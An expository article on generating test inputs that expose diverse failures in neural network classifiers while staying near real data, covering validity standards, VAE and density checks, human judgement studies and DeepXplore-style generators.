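# Finding diverse failures in neural networks with test inputs that stay close to real data

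## What a test of a neural network needs from its inputs, and why the needs conflict

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. Much of the research on testing networks concerns image classifiers, which take a picture as a grid of numbers and return a probability for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. Experiments often use MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each labelled from 0 to 9.

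Testing a neural network means running it on chosen inputs and looking for wrong outputs. Testers want to find many different failures before the network is used in a car or a hospital, because developers can repair or guard against each new kind they learn about. Testers also want the failures to occur on inputs the network could actually receive in use. Most of the difficulty in testing comes from trying to meet both goals at once.

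### What a held-out test set measures

Developers usually set part of their labelled data aside before training. For MNIST this held-out test set has 10,000 pictures. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treats the split as the trick on which the whole field rests. After training, the developers run the network on the held-out pictures and work out the share it gets wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call this the empirical error and write it as

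$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $D_e$ is the held-out set of inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and $\ell$ scores each prediction. In the simplest case, the score is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right.

The empirical error estimates the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average loss over the whole data distribution. The data distribution gives the probability of each kind of input. Nobody can write it down for handwriting or road traffic, so in practice people know it only through a sample, such as the training set. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for a sound estimate: the held-out data must be independent of the network, its items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. The first condition can weaken over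 time because, as Hardt notes, researchers may come to overfit to a benchmark they all use.

Even when every condition holds, the score is an average, so rare inputs barely affect it. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, which leaves only about 13 errors per 10,000 images to learn from. If some kind of input occurs once in 100,000, about nine in ten test sets of 10,000 will contain no example of it, and a network that always fails on it loses only 0.001 percentage points of accuracy.

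Failures this rare still matter once a system is widely used. In April 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles because the software could make them slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the recall followed severe weather in San Antonio, during which one of the cars entered a flooded road. Flooded roads are unusual, but any driver would recognize one. By the time of the recall, Waymo's safety statistics covered more than 170 million driverless miles.

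### Why a network accepts any input

Waiting for rare inputs is slow, so testers make their own. Networks differ from ordinary software in how they handle invalid inputs. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of a function that computes square roots, which a programmer writes to raise an exception when given a negative number. A classifier of animal pictures has no equivalent check. Given a picture of a car, it returns the name of an animal, because the picture has the right dimensions and the arithmetic goes through as usual.

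Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, trace the difference to structure. Ordinary code often has a check at the front, then one branch for the real work and another for errors. A network is layers of connected units with no such branches, and usually no output that means "error". What training aims at is a conditional promise,

$$\Pr\big(N(i) = S(i) \mid i \in V\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

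where $N$ is the network, $S$ the intended behaviour, $V$ the set of valid inputs and $\epsilon$ the error that the developers will tolerate. The promise does not cover anything outside $V$. An animal label on a picture of a car breaks no part of it, and no animal label would have been right.

Invalid tests also waste developers' time, because someone has to check whether each reported failure means anything. Dola and colleagues examined three earlier test generators, programs that produce new test inputs for a model. On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid by their check, and in the worst case all of them were. The invalid tests also distorted measures of thoroughness such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose activation passes a threshold on at least one test input. In a small digit classifier, 100 valid tests covered 69.2% of the neurons, and adding 100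 invalid ones raised the figure to 80.8%, so a tester who went by coverage would have kept the invalid tests.

However, the 42% figure depends on what "invalid" means. Dola and colleagues define valid inputs as those that belong to the data distribution, so their check rejects any input that is improbable under a model of the training data. An input can fail this check and still be easy for a person to read.

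### Valid inputs, seeds, oracles and failure modes

Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one to which a human who knows the domain can confidently give a label from the task's own list. A valid input need not be realistic, since a digitally altered dog may look very strange and still be plainly a dog. An input can also be valid and realistic without being close to the data. The flooded road was both, but it might well be far from ordinary driving footage by some measure of distance. A near-distribution input is one that is close to the sampled data by a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because the same picture can be close by one measure and far by another.

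For systems that act in a simulator, the rules of the simulated environment can determine which inputs to allow. *Where World Models Break* (2026) uses only inputs permitted by those rules to search for failures in world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will develop. In one case, changing from one legal starting point to another, without tampering with the image, raised the error in predicted position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. The paper does not estimate how often a deployed system would encounter such starting points, and a list of failures alone does not show this.

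Most test generators alter a seed, an existing input that the network usually classifies correctly. They also need an oracle, the rule that decides whether the output on a test counts as a failure. For a held-out picture, the oracle simply compares the prediction with the picture's label. A generated picture has no label, so testers usually assume label preservation, meaning that the altered input has the same correct label as its seed. For example, if the seed shows a 5 and the alteration was small, the altered picture should still show a 5.

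Under that assumption, a tester can use a prediction-inconsistency oracle, which counts a failure whenever the prediction differs from the prediction on the seed, so nobody has to look at the pictures. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) uses it together with a second oracle, which runs two networks on the same input and counts a failure when they disagree. Neither oracle detects errors directly. The first detects only a changed prediction, so if the alteration has turned the 5 into a 6, it counts a failure when the network correctly predicts 6. The second misses any mistake that both networks make.

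The remaining problem is how to count failures. One weakness in a network can make thousands of inputs fail, so a long list of failures may reveal very few weaknesses. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) therefore group misclassified inputs that have similar features and similar wrong predictions, and count each group as one fault. This assumes that similar inputs fail for the same reason. The assumption is hard to avoid because a network has no faulty line of code to point to. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) use the same approach in *CAFD* and note that two test sets with equal numbers of failures can expose very different numbers of faults.

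A failure mode is a group of failures that share a cause or share conditions that someone can describe. For example, "drives into standing water on fast roads" is a failure mode, and each drive into a particular flood is a single failure. For agents trained by trial and error, *DreamTest* (2026) similarly counts distinct failure behaviours separately from new failures, because a slight change to a known failing set-up often reproduces the same behaviour.

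### How testing differs from adversarial attack

Adversarial attacks differ from testing, although both search for inputs that produce wrong outputs and often use similar mathematics. An attack starts from a threat model, a statement of what an opponent can change and by how much. The attacker needs only one wrong prediction per picture, and success is the share of pictures on which the attack changes the prediction, with smaller changes to the picture preferred.

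A tester wants to find weaknesses that will show up in ordinary use, without assuming an attacker. Riccio and Tonella therefore assign pictures with carefully computed pixel noise to security testing, because cameras seldom produce such noise unless they are broken. A tester also needs variety, so finding one wrong prediction per picture is a poor result if it is the same kind of mistake each time.

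Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, compared their test generator, BayesWarp, with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, using 10,000 generated inputs from each. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, BayesWarp's failures fell into 8.3 different wrong classes on average, and AutoAttack's into 4.6. Retraining the network on BayesWarp's failures raised its accuracy by 0.41 percentage points, while retraining on AutoAttack's lowered it by 2.27. BayesWarp's inputs were also closer to the original data by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures as a separate pretrained network represents them. Lower scores are closer, and BayesWarp scored 67 to AutoAttack's 384. The order was the same on MNIST and on ImageNet, a much larger collection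 of photographs.

These scores measure what a tester wants, and AutoAttack was not built to do well on them, so they do not show that BayesWarp is the better tool for an attacker. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes for any picture, so 8.3 is close to the maximum, and a count of wrong classes can hardly register more variety, whatever the causes of the failures. The high FID of the attack pictures is a little surprising, because attacks usually try to keep their changes too small to notice. A likely explanation is that faint noise shifts the statistics of a pretrained network much more than it shifts a person's impression. If so, the same pictures are close to the data by pixel distance but far from it by FID.

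### The limit on distance, too loose and too tight

The tester's task can now take a more exact form. Let $n$ be the number of tests that the budget allows, and let $d(x)$ be the distance of an input $x$ from the data, or from its seed, by whatever measure the tester has chosen. The tester picks inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ so as to

$$\text{maximise } M(x_1, \dots, x_n) \quad \text{subject to } d(x_i) \le \delta \text{ for every } i$$

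where $M$ is the number of distinct failure modes among the tests and $\delta$ is the limit on distance. The formula leaves open how to measure distance, where to set the limit and when two failures belong to the same mode. Different choices can give very different results on the same network.

Riccio and Tonella's experiments show that a test input can change so much that its original label no longer applies. They ran five generators, starting every digit test from a 5, and had 220 people judge the results. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, only 38% of the valid inputs on average still showed the digit they started from. The clearest case is Sinvad, which uses a generative model, a model trained on data to produce new examples resembling it. People accepted 90% of Sinvad's pictures as house numbers, but only 9% of those valid pictures kept their label. One picture that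 began as a 5 had become a 1. Sinvad counted all of these pictures as failures of the network, but in many of them the network may have read the new digit correctly.

Some of that loss probably comes from the photographs, which are small and blurry. The two people who judged each picture disagreed about whether it was valid in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. Even with DLFuzz, a generator that changes pixels only slightly, just half of the SVHN images kept their labels.

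When DLFuzz was run on the clean digits of MNIST, people judged all of its tests valid, and 99% kept their label. But each test was just an existing 5 with faint noise added. Riccio and Tonella warn that generators of this kind may stay confined to the regions they can reach from their seeds and leave other valid regions untested. For example, adding faint noise to pictures of dry roads will not produce a picture of a flooded road.

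Duan, Dwyer and Yang built a generator, LATTE, that moves a seed input towards an example of another class, using the internal coordinates of a generative model. In one experiment, they divided the path into ten steps. Longer moves exposed more failures, but past the fifth step the images increasingly resembled the other class, so they capped LATTE at five steps. A tight limit like this helps keep the labels correct, but it can also exclude failures further from the seed.

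### A worked example with two failure regions

The trade-off is easy to calculate when a single number describes each input. Suppose that this number, $z$, follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For example, $z$ could be the brightness of a street scene, with glare at the high end and near-darkness at the low end. Suppose also that the system fails in two regions of $z$, and that the failures have different causes and so count as two failure modes.

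| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| The system fails when | $z > 2$ | $z < -3.5$ |
| Probability of such an input | 0.02275 | 0.00023 |
| Expected failures in 10,000 random tests | about 228 | about 2 |
| Chance that 10,000 random tests miss the region | practically zero | about 10% |
| Share of the region's probability inside $-3 < z < 3$ | 94% | 0% |

Random tests drawn from the distribution give an unbiased estimate of how often the system fails, but about 99% of the failures they find are in A. The chance that a run of 10,000 tests misses B altogether is $(1 - 0.00023)^{10{,}000}$, or about one in ten. In roughly a third of such runs the tester sees B once or not at all, and a single odd failure among more than 200 is easy to dismiss as a fluke. A 95% chance of seeing B at least once takes about 13,000 tests, which is practical here, but if B were a thousand times rarer it would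 take 13 million.

Suppose the tester allows only inputs with $z$ between $-3$ and $3$, to keep the tests close to the data. This rule admits 99.7% of real inputs and keeps 94% of A's probability, but it excludes B entirely. Ten thousand tests under this rule still produce about 215 failures, all in A, and running more tests will never find any in B.

Dropping the rule is not enough. A search program scored on the number of failures it finds, with no limit on distance, can raise $z$ to 10 or 50 and find any number of failures, all of them in A. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 with probability about $8 \times 10^{-24}$, so no real system will encounter such an input, and a scene that bright might be a white rectangle that nobody could label. Bounds of $-4$ and $4$ would work much better, keeping 86% of B's probability, but a tester who does not yet know where B lies has no particular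 reason to choose 4 over 3.

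## Deciding which inputs are valid, and checking them

In the brightness example, a single number described every input, so the tester could write down a rule, even if the exact limit was debatable. A small colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and nobody can write bounds on those numbers that admit every readable house number and exclude everything else. The tester therefore has to choose a standard for which inputs to allow and find a way to apply it to thousands of generated tests. Some of the confusing results in this field arose because researchers built a check for one standard and then graded it by another.

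### Three standards, and inputs on which they disagree

Many researchers allow only inputs that are close to the training data. The network was trained on similar inputs, which is a reason to expect correct answers, and a program can measure closeness without anyone looking at the images. But the training set is only a sample, and it leaves out conditions for which the developers collected no data. A tester may particularly want to find failures in those conditions.

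Riccio and Tonella instead ask whether a person can confidently label the input. The person's label can also be used to tell whether the network was wrong, which closeness to real data cannot. Reviewers applied a similar standard to *Cityscape-Adverse* (2024), a set of street scenes edited to show conditions such as rain and snow. They kept pictures with slightly wrong colours if the main objects were still easy to recognise, and discarded pictures if the editing had changed the scene's layout. Between 93% and 100% of the pictures passed, depending on the group.

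A tester can also count an input as valid if it falls within the system's operational design domain, which is the written description of the conditions the system is meant to work in, such as roads, weather and speeds. A car's domain might include heavy rain at night even if the training footage does not. This is easy to check in a simulator, where the tester sets the weather and speed, but harder to check in a photograph.

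SmartInside AI, which sells networks that find defects in power-grid equipment, encountered the differences between these standards when it wanted to know how well a network trained on photographs from South Korea would work in Canadian winters. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company added synthetic snow to its Korean pictures. Equipment under moderate snow belongs to the domain the company was testing for, and an expert can still see whether an insulator is cracked, but the picture may be far from the training data. In another picture, a white-out hides the equipment. White-outs happen in Canada, so a written description of the domain could well include them. But no expert could find a defect in that picture, so there is no correct label to compare with the network's output. The picture could only test something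 else, such as whether the system warns its operator that the equipment is not visible.

An input can also be easy to recognise but outside the domain. *Does Feasibility Matter?* (2025) gives the example of a 2008 Audi RS 4 convertible in neon pink, a colour Audi never sold it in. People who know the car would still recognise it, but a domain limited to factory colours would exclude it, even though an owner could repaint one. In the paper, six people rated how natural pictures looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Pictures of things that exist averaged 3.94 and pictures of things that do not averaged 3.96, so looking natural is poor evidence that a scene could occur.

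### How a variational autoencoder becomes a validity check

Most of the automated checks in this literature measure closeness to the training data, and many use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model made of two networks. The encoder takes a picture and outputs a mean and a variance for each of a small number of latent coordinates. The decoder converts a point sampled from that distribution back into a picture. Training adjusts both networks to make the output resemble the input, while a second term in the objective keeps the distribution of latent coordinates close to a standard normal.

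The latent list is much shorter than the list of pixels, so a VAE cannot just copy its input. It reconstructs pictures well if they resemble its training pictures, and usually less well if they don't. The tester can therefore train a VAE on the same data as the network under test, score how well the VAE reconstructs each generated test, and reject tests that score worse than a threshold, though that threshold is difficult to set.

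Dola and colleagues use a decoder that produces a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for every pixel. Their score, the reconstruction probability, measures how probable the original picture is under those values. Averaged over $L$ random draws $z_1, \dots, z_L$ from the encoder's distribution, it is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p_\theta\big(x \mid \mu_{z_l}, \sigma_{z_l}\big)$$

The check that later papers call DAIV (distribution-aware input validation) uses examples of inputs to reject when setting its threshold. These come from a second dataset with pictures of the same size but an unrelated subject. For the digits of MNIST, the second dataset is Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes, and for the house numbers of SVHN it is CIFAR-10. The threshold is chosen from many candidates for the highest F-measure, a score that balances wrongly rejecting valid inputs against accepting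 invalid ones. The MNIST check wrongly rejected 0.3% of real digits and let through 1.4% of the clothes. The SVHN check wrongly rejected 2.4% of real house numbers and let through 6.2% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

These error rates are low, but telling a shirt from a digit is easy. A generated test is usually a flawed digit, and Dola and colleagues did not measure the check's accuracy on those.

SelfOracle needs no second dataset. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built it to warn a self-driving car that it has entered unfamiliar conditions. Its score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the pixels of a picture and those of its reconstruction. They compute this error for every frame of normal driving and fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the results. The tester then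 chooses a false-alarm rate $\epsilon$, the share of normal frames that the check may reject, and sets the threshold at

$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the fitted curve. In their example the curve has shape 15 and rate 392, which gives a mean error of $15/392 \approx 0.038$. A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 0.065, and a rate of 0.01% puts it at about 0.086. The chosen rate controls only how often the check rejects normal inputs. How many invalid inputs get through depends on how badly the VAE reconstructs them, and the tester does not choose that.

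Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle on simulated cars. They trained the driving networks in the simulator's normal conditions and then added rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle. Over 72 simulations, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with false alarms about 1% of the time in normal conditions. This is good evidence that reconstruction error rises in conditions where a network is likely to fail. For a tester, however, that is a reason not to use the same threshold to filter out invalid inputs. In one simulated drive, the error passed the threshold in heavy rain at night, just as the car drove off the road, so a filter would have discarded that test.

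### What density checks do to a set of tests

Dola and colleagues applied their VAE check to three test generators on eight networks, four for MNIST and four for SVHN. DeepXplore changes the lighting of a picture or covers parts of it, DLFuzz adds faint noise, and DeepConcolic adapts a method that solves for inputs with a chosen effect inside a program. The check rejected 42% of the tests on average, but the rate varied widely. It rejected every DeepConcolic test. On the MNIST networks, it rejected over 90% of the DeepXplore tests with a single small patch and under 1% of those with several tiny black patches. For tests with changed lighting, it rejected 94% on one MNIST network and under 1% on two others.

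The effect on neuron coverage was just as uneven. The rise in the earlier example amounts to six neurons, because that network has only 52. More persuasive evidence comes from the results over all the networks, generators and four coverage measures, where the rejected tests reached at least as much coverage as the accepted ones 72% of the time.

Dola and colleagues then repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a generative model that predicts a picture pixel by pixel and computes its density directly. PixelCNN++ again rejected all of DeepConcolic's tests, but the results for DLFuzz were very different. On one MNIST network, the VAE had rejected under 1% of DLFuzz's tests, while PixelCNN++ rejected all of them. Both checks had an F-measure of 0.99 at telling digits from clothes. Two checks can therefore perform equally well on an unrelated dataset and still disagree about which generated tests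 are valid.

A density model can also steer the search. Dola and colleagues add the reconstruction probability to the test generator's own objective, which rewards wrong predictions and neuron coverage, and change the picture step by step in the direction that raises the sum:

$$x \leftarrow x + s\,\nabla_x\big[\,\text{obj}_{\text{test}}(x) + \lambda\, p(x)\,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the weight of the density. The program keeps a picture only if the network gets it wrong and the picture's reconstruction probability is above the threshold. With DeepXplore's objective and 200 seeds for each dataset, this method produced 5.6 times as many accepted tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. The average time per accepted test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

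The same VAE was used to guide the search and to count the successes, so some improvement was almost certain. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*, tried joint optimisation with several density and distance checks and asked people to judge the results. With the same 100 seeds, the number of valid tests rose by 2 to 10 in some cases and did not change in the others. People had already accepted most of the original tests, so there was little room for improvement by their standard.

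Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, gives a different reason for filtering: tests close to the data are more useful for repair. Berend scored tests with Outlier Exposure, which trains a network on example outliers so that it can flag others, and rejected any test that scored beyond the 99th percentile of the training data. On CIFAR-10 this removed 55% of the failures from a search guided by neuron coverage, but only 10% from one guided by a finer measure of coverage. Berend then retrained the networks with 10,000 failures added to the training set and measured accuracy on 2,000 others. Retraining on failures that had passed the filter gave 10.05% better accuracy than retraining on failures chosen at random. When Berend used only failures the filter had rejected, accuracy fell by 54.62% on average.

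This large drop suggests that retraining on failures far from the data can do real damage. But nobody checked whether the rejected pictures were readable. The comparison also depends on the 2,000 failures used for measurement. If most of them were close to the data, retraining on similar failures would naturally help more.

### How often the checks agree with people

Riccio and Tonella compared DAIV and SelfOracle with human judgement of whether test inputs are valid. They generated the inputs with DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus. Sinvad changes the latent coordinates of a generative model, Feature Perturbations changes values in such a model's early layers, and DeepJanus redraws a digit as an outline and bends it. Each generator produced 100 failing tests for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, and all but DeepJanus produced 20 for ImageNet. Two assessors saw each picture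 and either named what it showed or marked it as outside the task. Riccio and Tonella dropped pictures on which the two disagreed about validity.

The automated checks classified 84% of the tests as valid. The table shows some of the cases where the checks and the people differed most. Its last column gives the share of valid tests that still showed their original class.

| Generator and task | DAIV accepted | SelfOracle accepted | People accepted | Kept their label |
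|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, MNIST | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| Sinvad, MNIST | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Sinvad, SVHN | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| DeepJanus, SVHN | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |

The VAEs reject some valid inputs and accept some invalid ones, which Riccio and Tonella attribute to their dependence on low-level features. Every MNIST picture has a black background, so a little grey noise makes a digit unusual for the VAE even though it is still readable. DeepJanus produces black-and-white house numbers, unlike the colour photographs in SVHN. ImageNet photographs, by contrast, contain so many textures and edges that a VAE trained on them can reconstruct almost anything, including the jumbles of unrelated parts that Sinvad generates.

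Agreement with people averaged 78% over both checks and all three tasks. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but people accepted most of the pictures, and by the published counts a rule that accepted every picture would have agreed with them about 88% of the time. The two checks did very little to filter out unreadable pictures. Both accepted all 25 pictures that people rejected on MNIST (19) and ImageNet (6). On SVHN, people rejected 70 pictures, of which DAIV also rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29. However, 30 of DAIV's 40 and all of SelfOracle's 29 were DeepJanus pictures, and both checks also rejected all 46 of the DeepJanus pictures for SVHN that people could read.

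The two checks also don't test whether an input keeps its label. A 5 that has become a neat 1 still resembles the digits a VAE was trained on. This is how Sinvad could score best on the automated checks even though so few of its house-number images kept their label. On MNIST, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations kept the label in just over half of their valid tests.

Some of these percentages are based on very few pictures. The 60% for Sinvad on ImageNet is 6 of the 10 pictures the assessors agreed on, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 88%. They disagreed about the other 10. All the tests started from one class per task, a 5 for digits and a pizza for ImageNet. A 5 may turn into another digit more or less easily than a 0 does, so label preservation rates might be quite different for other classes.

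Zhang and colleagues tested more kinds of check, on MNIST and on road pictures from Udacity's driving dataset. They used DAIV, PixelCNN++ and two checks that measure distance between features, the values that a network computes from a picture. DeepKNN measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example, and DeepSVDD measures the distance to the centre of a sphere fitted around the training examples. On average, DeepKNN agreed with people most often on MNIST (72%) and DeepSVDD on the driving pictures (77%), while the worst average was 49%. Again, accepting everything would have scored about 84% on MNIST and 75% on the driving pictures. Sinvad's driving pictures were so blurred that people rejected all 100 of them, but DAIV and DeepSVDD accepted all 100, DeepKNN accepted nearly all, and only PixelCNN++ rejected most.

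Human judgement also varied between the studies. People accepted 52% of Sinvad's MNIST tests in Zhang and colleagues' study and 100% in Riccio and Tonella's. The studies used different seeds and worded their questions differently. Zhang and colleagues also asked a third person to settle disagreements, whereas Riccio and Tonella dropped the disputed pictures. It is hard to tell how much each difference contributed.

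### Why a high density does not show that an input belongs

A better density model may not fix these failures. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that can compute its density exactly, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then measured the density it gave to house numbers from SVHN. In bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density, unseen CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46 and house numbers averaged 2.39. Over 3,072 dimensions the gap is about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house number roughly $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical unseen CIFAR-10 picture. Pictures of a single flat colour had the highest density of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

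The same thing happened with a VAE and with PixelCNN, and averaging five Glow models did not prevent it. A model trained on images of clothes also assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothes. The effect runs in only one direction, so a model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

Part of the explanation is easiest to see with a single number in place of a picture. Suppose that the model is a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the new data have the same mean as the training data and variance $v$. The average log density of the new data is then

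$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x)] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{v}{2\sigma^2}$$

which rises as $v$ falls. Data bunched around the mean always score better than the training data themselves. Nalisnick and colleagues derive an approximate version of this for Glow and find that it fits. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures and vary less in all three colours, so in their phrase SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They could raise the density of any picture by making it greyer.

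The images with the highest density are ones the model would almost never produce, because density is probability per unit of volume, and in high dimensions nearly all the volume is away from the centre. For a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest where every coordinate is zero. But the squared distance of a random draw from that point is about 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78, so practically no draw falls near the centre. A rule that accepts every input above some density would still accept the centre and everything around it.

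Dola and colleagues knew of this result and chose MNIST and SVHN because it does not occur in models trained on those datasets. That choice protects the step where they set the threshold, but it may not protect the later steps, because a generated test can be blurred or nearly blank. The accepted driving pictures in Zhang and colleagues' study seem to show a related problem, since blurring removes variation and probably makes a picture easier to reconstruct.

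Researchers have since found scores that do separate the two datasets. One method divides the density by that of a second model meant to capture only the background. It ranks a CIFAR-10 picture above a house number 93% of the time, and all three variants of the method in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) did better. These results don't establish whether a score can also separate readable altered house numbers from unreadable ones, and the tester needs labels from people to check that.

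### Checks that use people's labels, and the failures that need them most

Ghobari and colleagues' check, HiL-TV, relies on human labels. For each altered picture, it computes 13 measures of similarity to the source picture, including a VAE's reconstruction error. People first label a small share of the pairs of source and altered pictures as valid or invalid, and those labels train a simple classifier. The classifier then labels every pair on which its confidence is high enough, a person labels a small batch of the rest, and the cycle repeats until every pair is labeled.

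On the power-grid pictures, HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the pairs, and 99% when they labelled 43%. On altered CIFAR-10 pictures, reaching the same accuracies required labelling 49% and 82% of the pairs. Only 54% of the power-grid pairs were valid, so accepting all of them would have given poor accuracy. The reported accuracies include the pairs that people labelled, which are correct by definition. Without those pairs, the 96% falls to about 95% for the power-grid pictures and 92% for CIFAR-10, still far better than the earlier checks. Using 13 measures instead of the VAE's error alone improved accuracy by 15% on average.

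The method has drawbacks that these figures don't reflect. It needs a source picture for each test, so it does not suit pictures generated from scratch. Labelling the power-grid pictures also took two rounds. Ordinary labellers could spot distorted pictures, although they disagreed on about 13% of them. Only the company's experts could tell whether the added snow had hidden a crack or created one.

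Testers can also use a large vision-language model, which reads pictures and text, as the judge. *Gen-n-Val* (2025) does this for synthetic training pictures. People reviewed 300 accepted and 300 rejected pictures and found that 5.7% of the acceptances and 32% of the rejections were wrong. The model rejected one picture of an egg because the shell was cracked and the instructions asked for an intact object. Such strictness makes sense for training data, where a bad picture does more harm than a missing one. It is a bigger problem in testing, because an unusual but readable input like the cracked egg might expose a failure. For edited driving scenes, a check in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) missed invalid pictures in 3% of cases in a sample of 108 pairs. Its similarity scores correlated with people's opinions at 0.63.

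A low error rate over all tests can hide a high one among the failures. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a generator that edits photographs with language and image models. People confirmed the intended content in 99.7% of 300 randomly chosen results. Among the pictures that the tested classifier got wrong, they confirmed only 82.7%. This is what one should expect, because an edit that destroys the object will usually also change the prediction. Let $q$ be the share of all tests that are invalid, $a$ the share of invalid tests that count as failures, and $b$ the share of valid tests that do. Then

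$$\Pr(\text{invalid} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)\,b}$$

If 1% of tests are invalid, 90% of those count as failures, and the network fails on 5% of valid tests, then about 15% of the reported failures are invalid. If a better network fails on only 0.5% of valid tests, the share rises to about 65% with the same generator. In earlier work, Riccio and Tonella had found that failing tests were more likely to be invalid when the network was good. A tester with little time for manual checks should therefore spend it on the failures and expect to need more time as the network improves.

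According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), many studies show example pictures as evidence that their tests look natural, and report how many tests people judged valid. Some recent studies ask people more precise questions. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) records label preservation and realism separately, and includes an "Unsure" answer so that ambiguous pictures show up in the results. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors discussed each disagreement until they reached a decision, which works for small samples (25 pictures in one MNIST condition). For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), people rated 250 synthetic road scenes without knowing which pictures were real. For both realism and physical plausibility, 91% of the synthetic scenes had a median rating of at least 4 out of 5.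 These scenes had passed an earlier review, so the figure describes the finished set, not the generator's raw output.

Researchers can also test whether a failure happens in reality, instead of judging how a picture looks. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) describes tests on rendered scenes of a car's interior, with passengers and objects such as a phone or a baby seat. The researchers rebuilt a random sample of the scenes in a real car with three volunteers and real objects, producing 53 pairs of rendered and real pictures. The tested system was right on both pictures or wrong on both for 89% of the features compared. The sample included both passing and failing tests, so the share of failures that would recur in a real car could be higher or lower than 89%.

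## Altering existing inputs

Most random changes to the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit either leave the prediction the same or spoil the picture, so a generator that makes new inputs from seeds needs a rule for choosing what to change. For several years, the usual rule was to look for changes that activate neurons no earlier test had activated. Most experiments since then have produced evidence against this rule, and some newer generators don't use it.

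### Climbing towards disagreement and unused neurons

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage as an equivalent of code coverage for neural networks. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares neuron coverage with statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that a set of tests runs. Code coverage reveals almost nothing about a network, because every input runs the same lines of code. In Pei and colleagues' experiments, ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code for every network but activated at most 34% of the neurons.

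DeepXplore needs several networks trained for the same task, and a seed that all of them put in the same class $c$. It picks one network $F_j$ at random, along with a neuron $n$ that no test has activated so far, and then changes the picture to increase

$$\text{obj}(x) = \sum_{k \ne j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of the chosen unused neuron. The first term rises when the other networks give the original class a higher probability, the second when $F_j$ gives it a lower one, and the third when the neuron becomes more active. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the three terms.

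The gradient of this sum gives, for each pixel, how much the sum would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. DeepXplore changes the pixel values by one step along the gradient, recomputes the gradient and repeats until $F_j$ disagrees with the other networks. To keep the pictures plausible, it alters the gradient before each step. For changes in lighting, for example, it averages the gradient over the picture and makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount.

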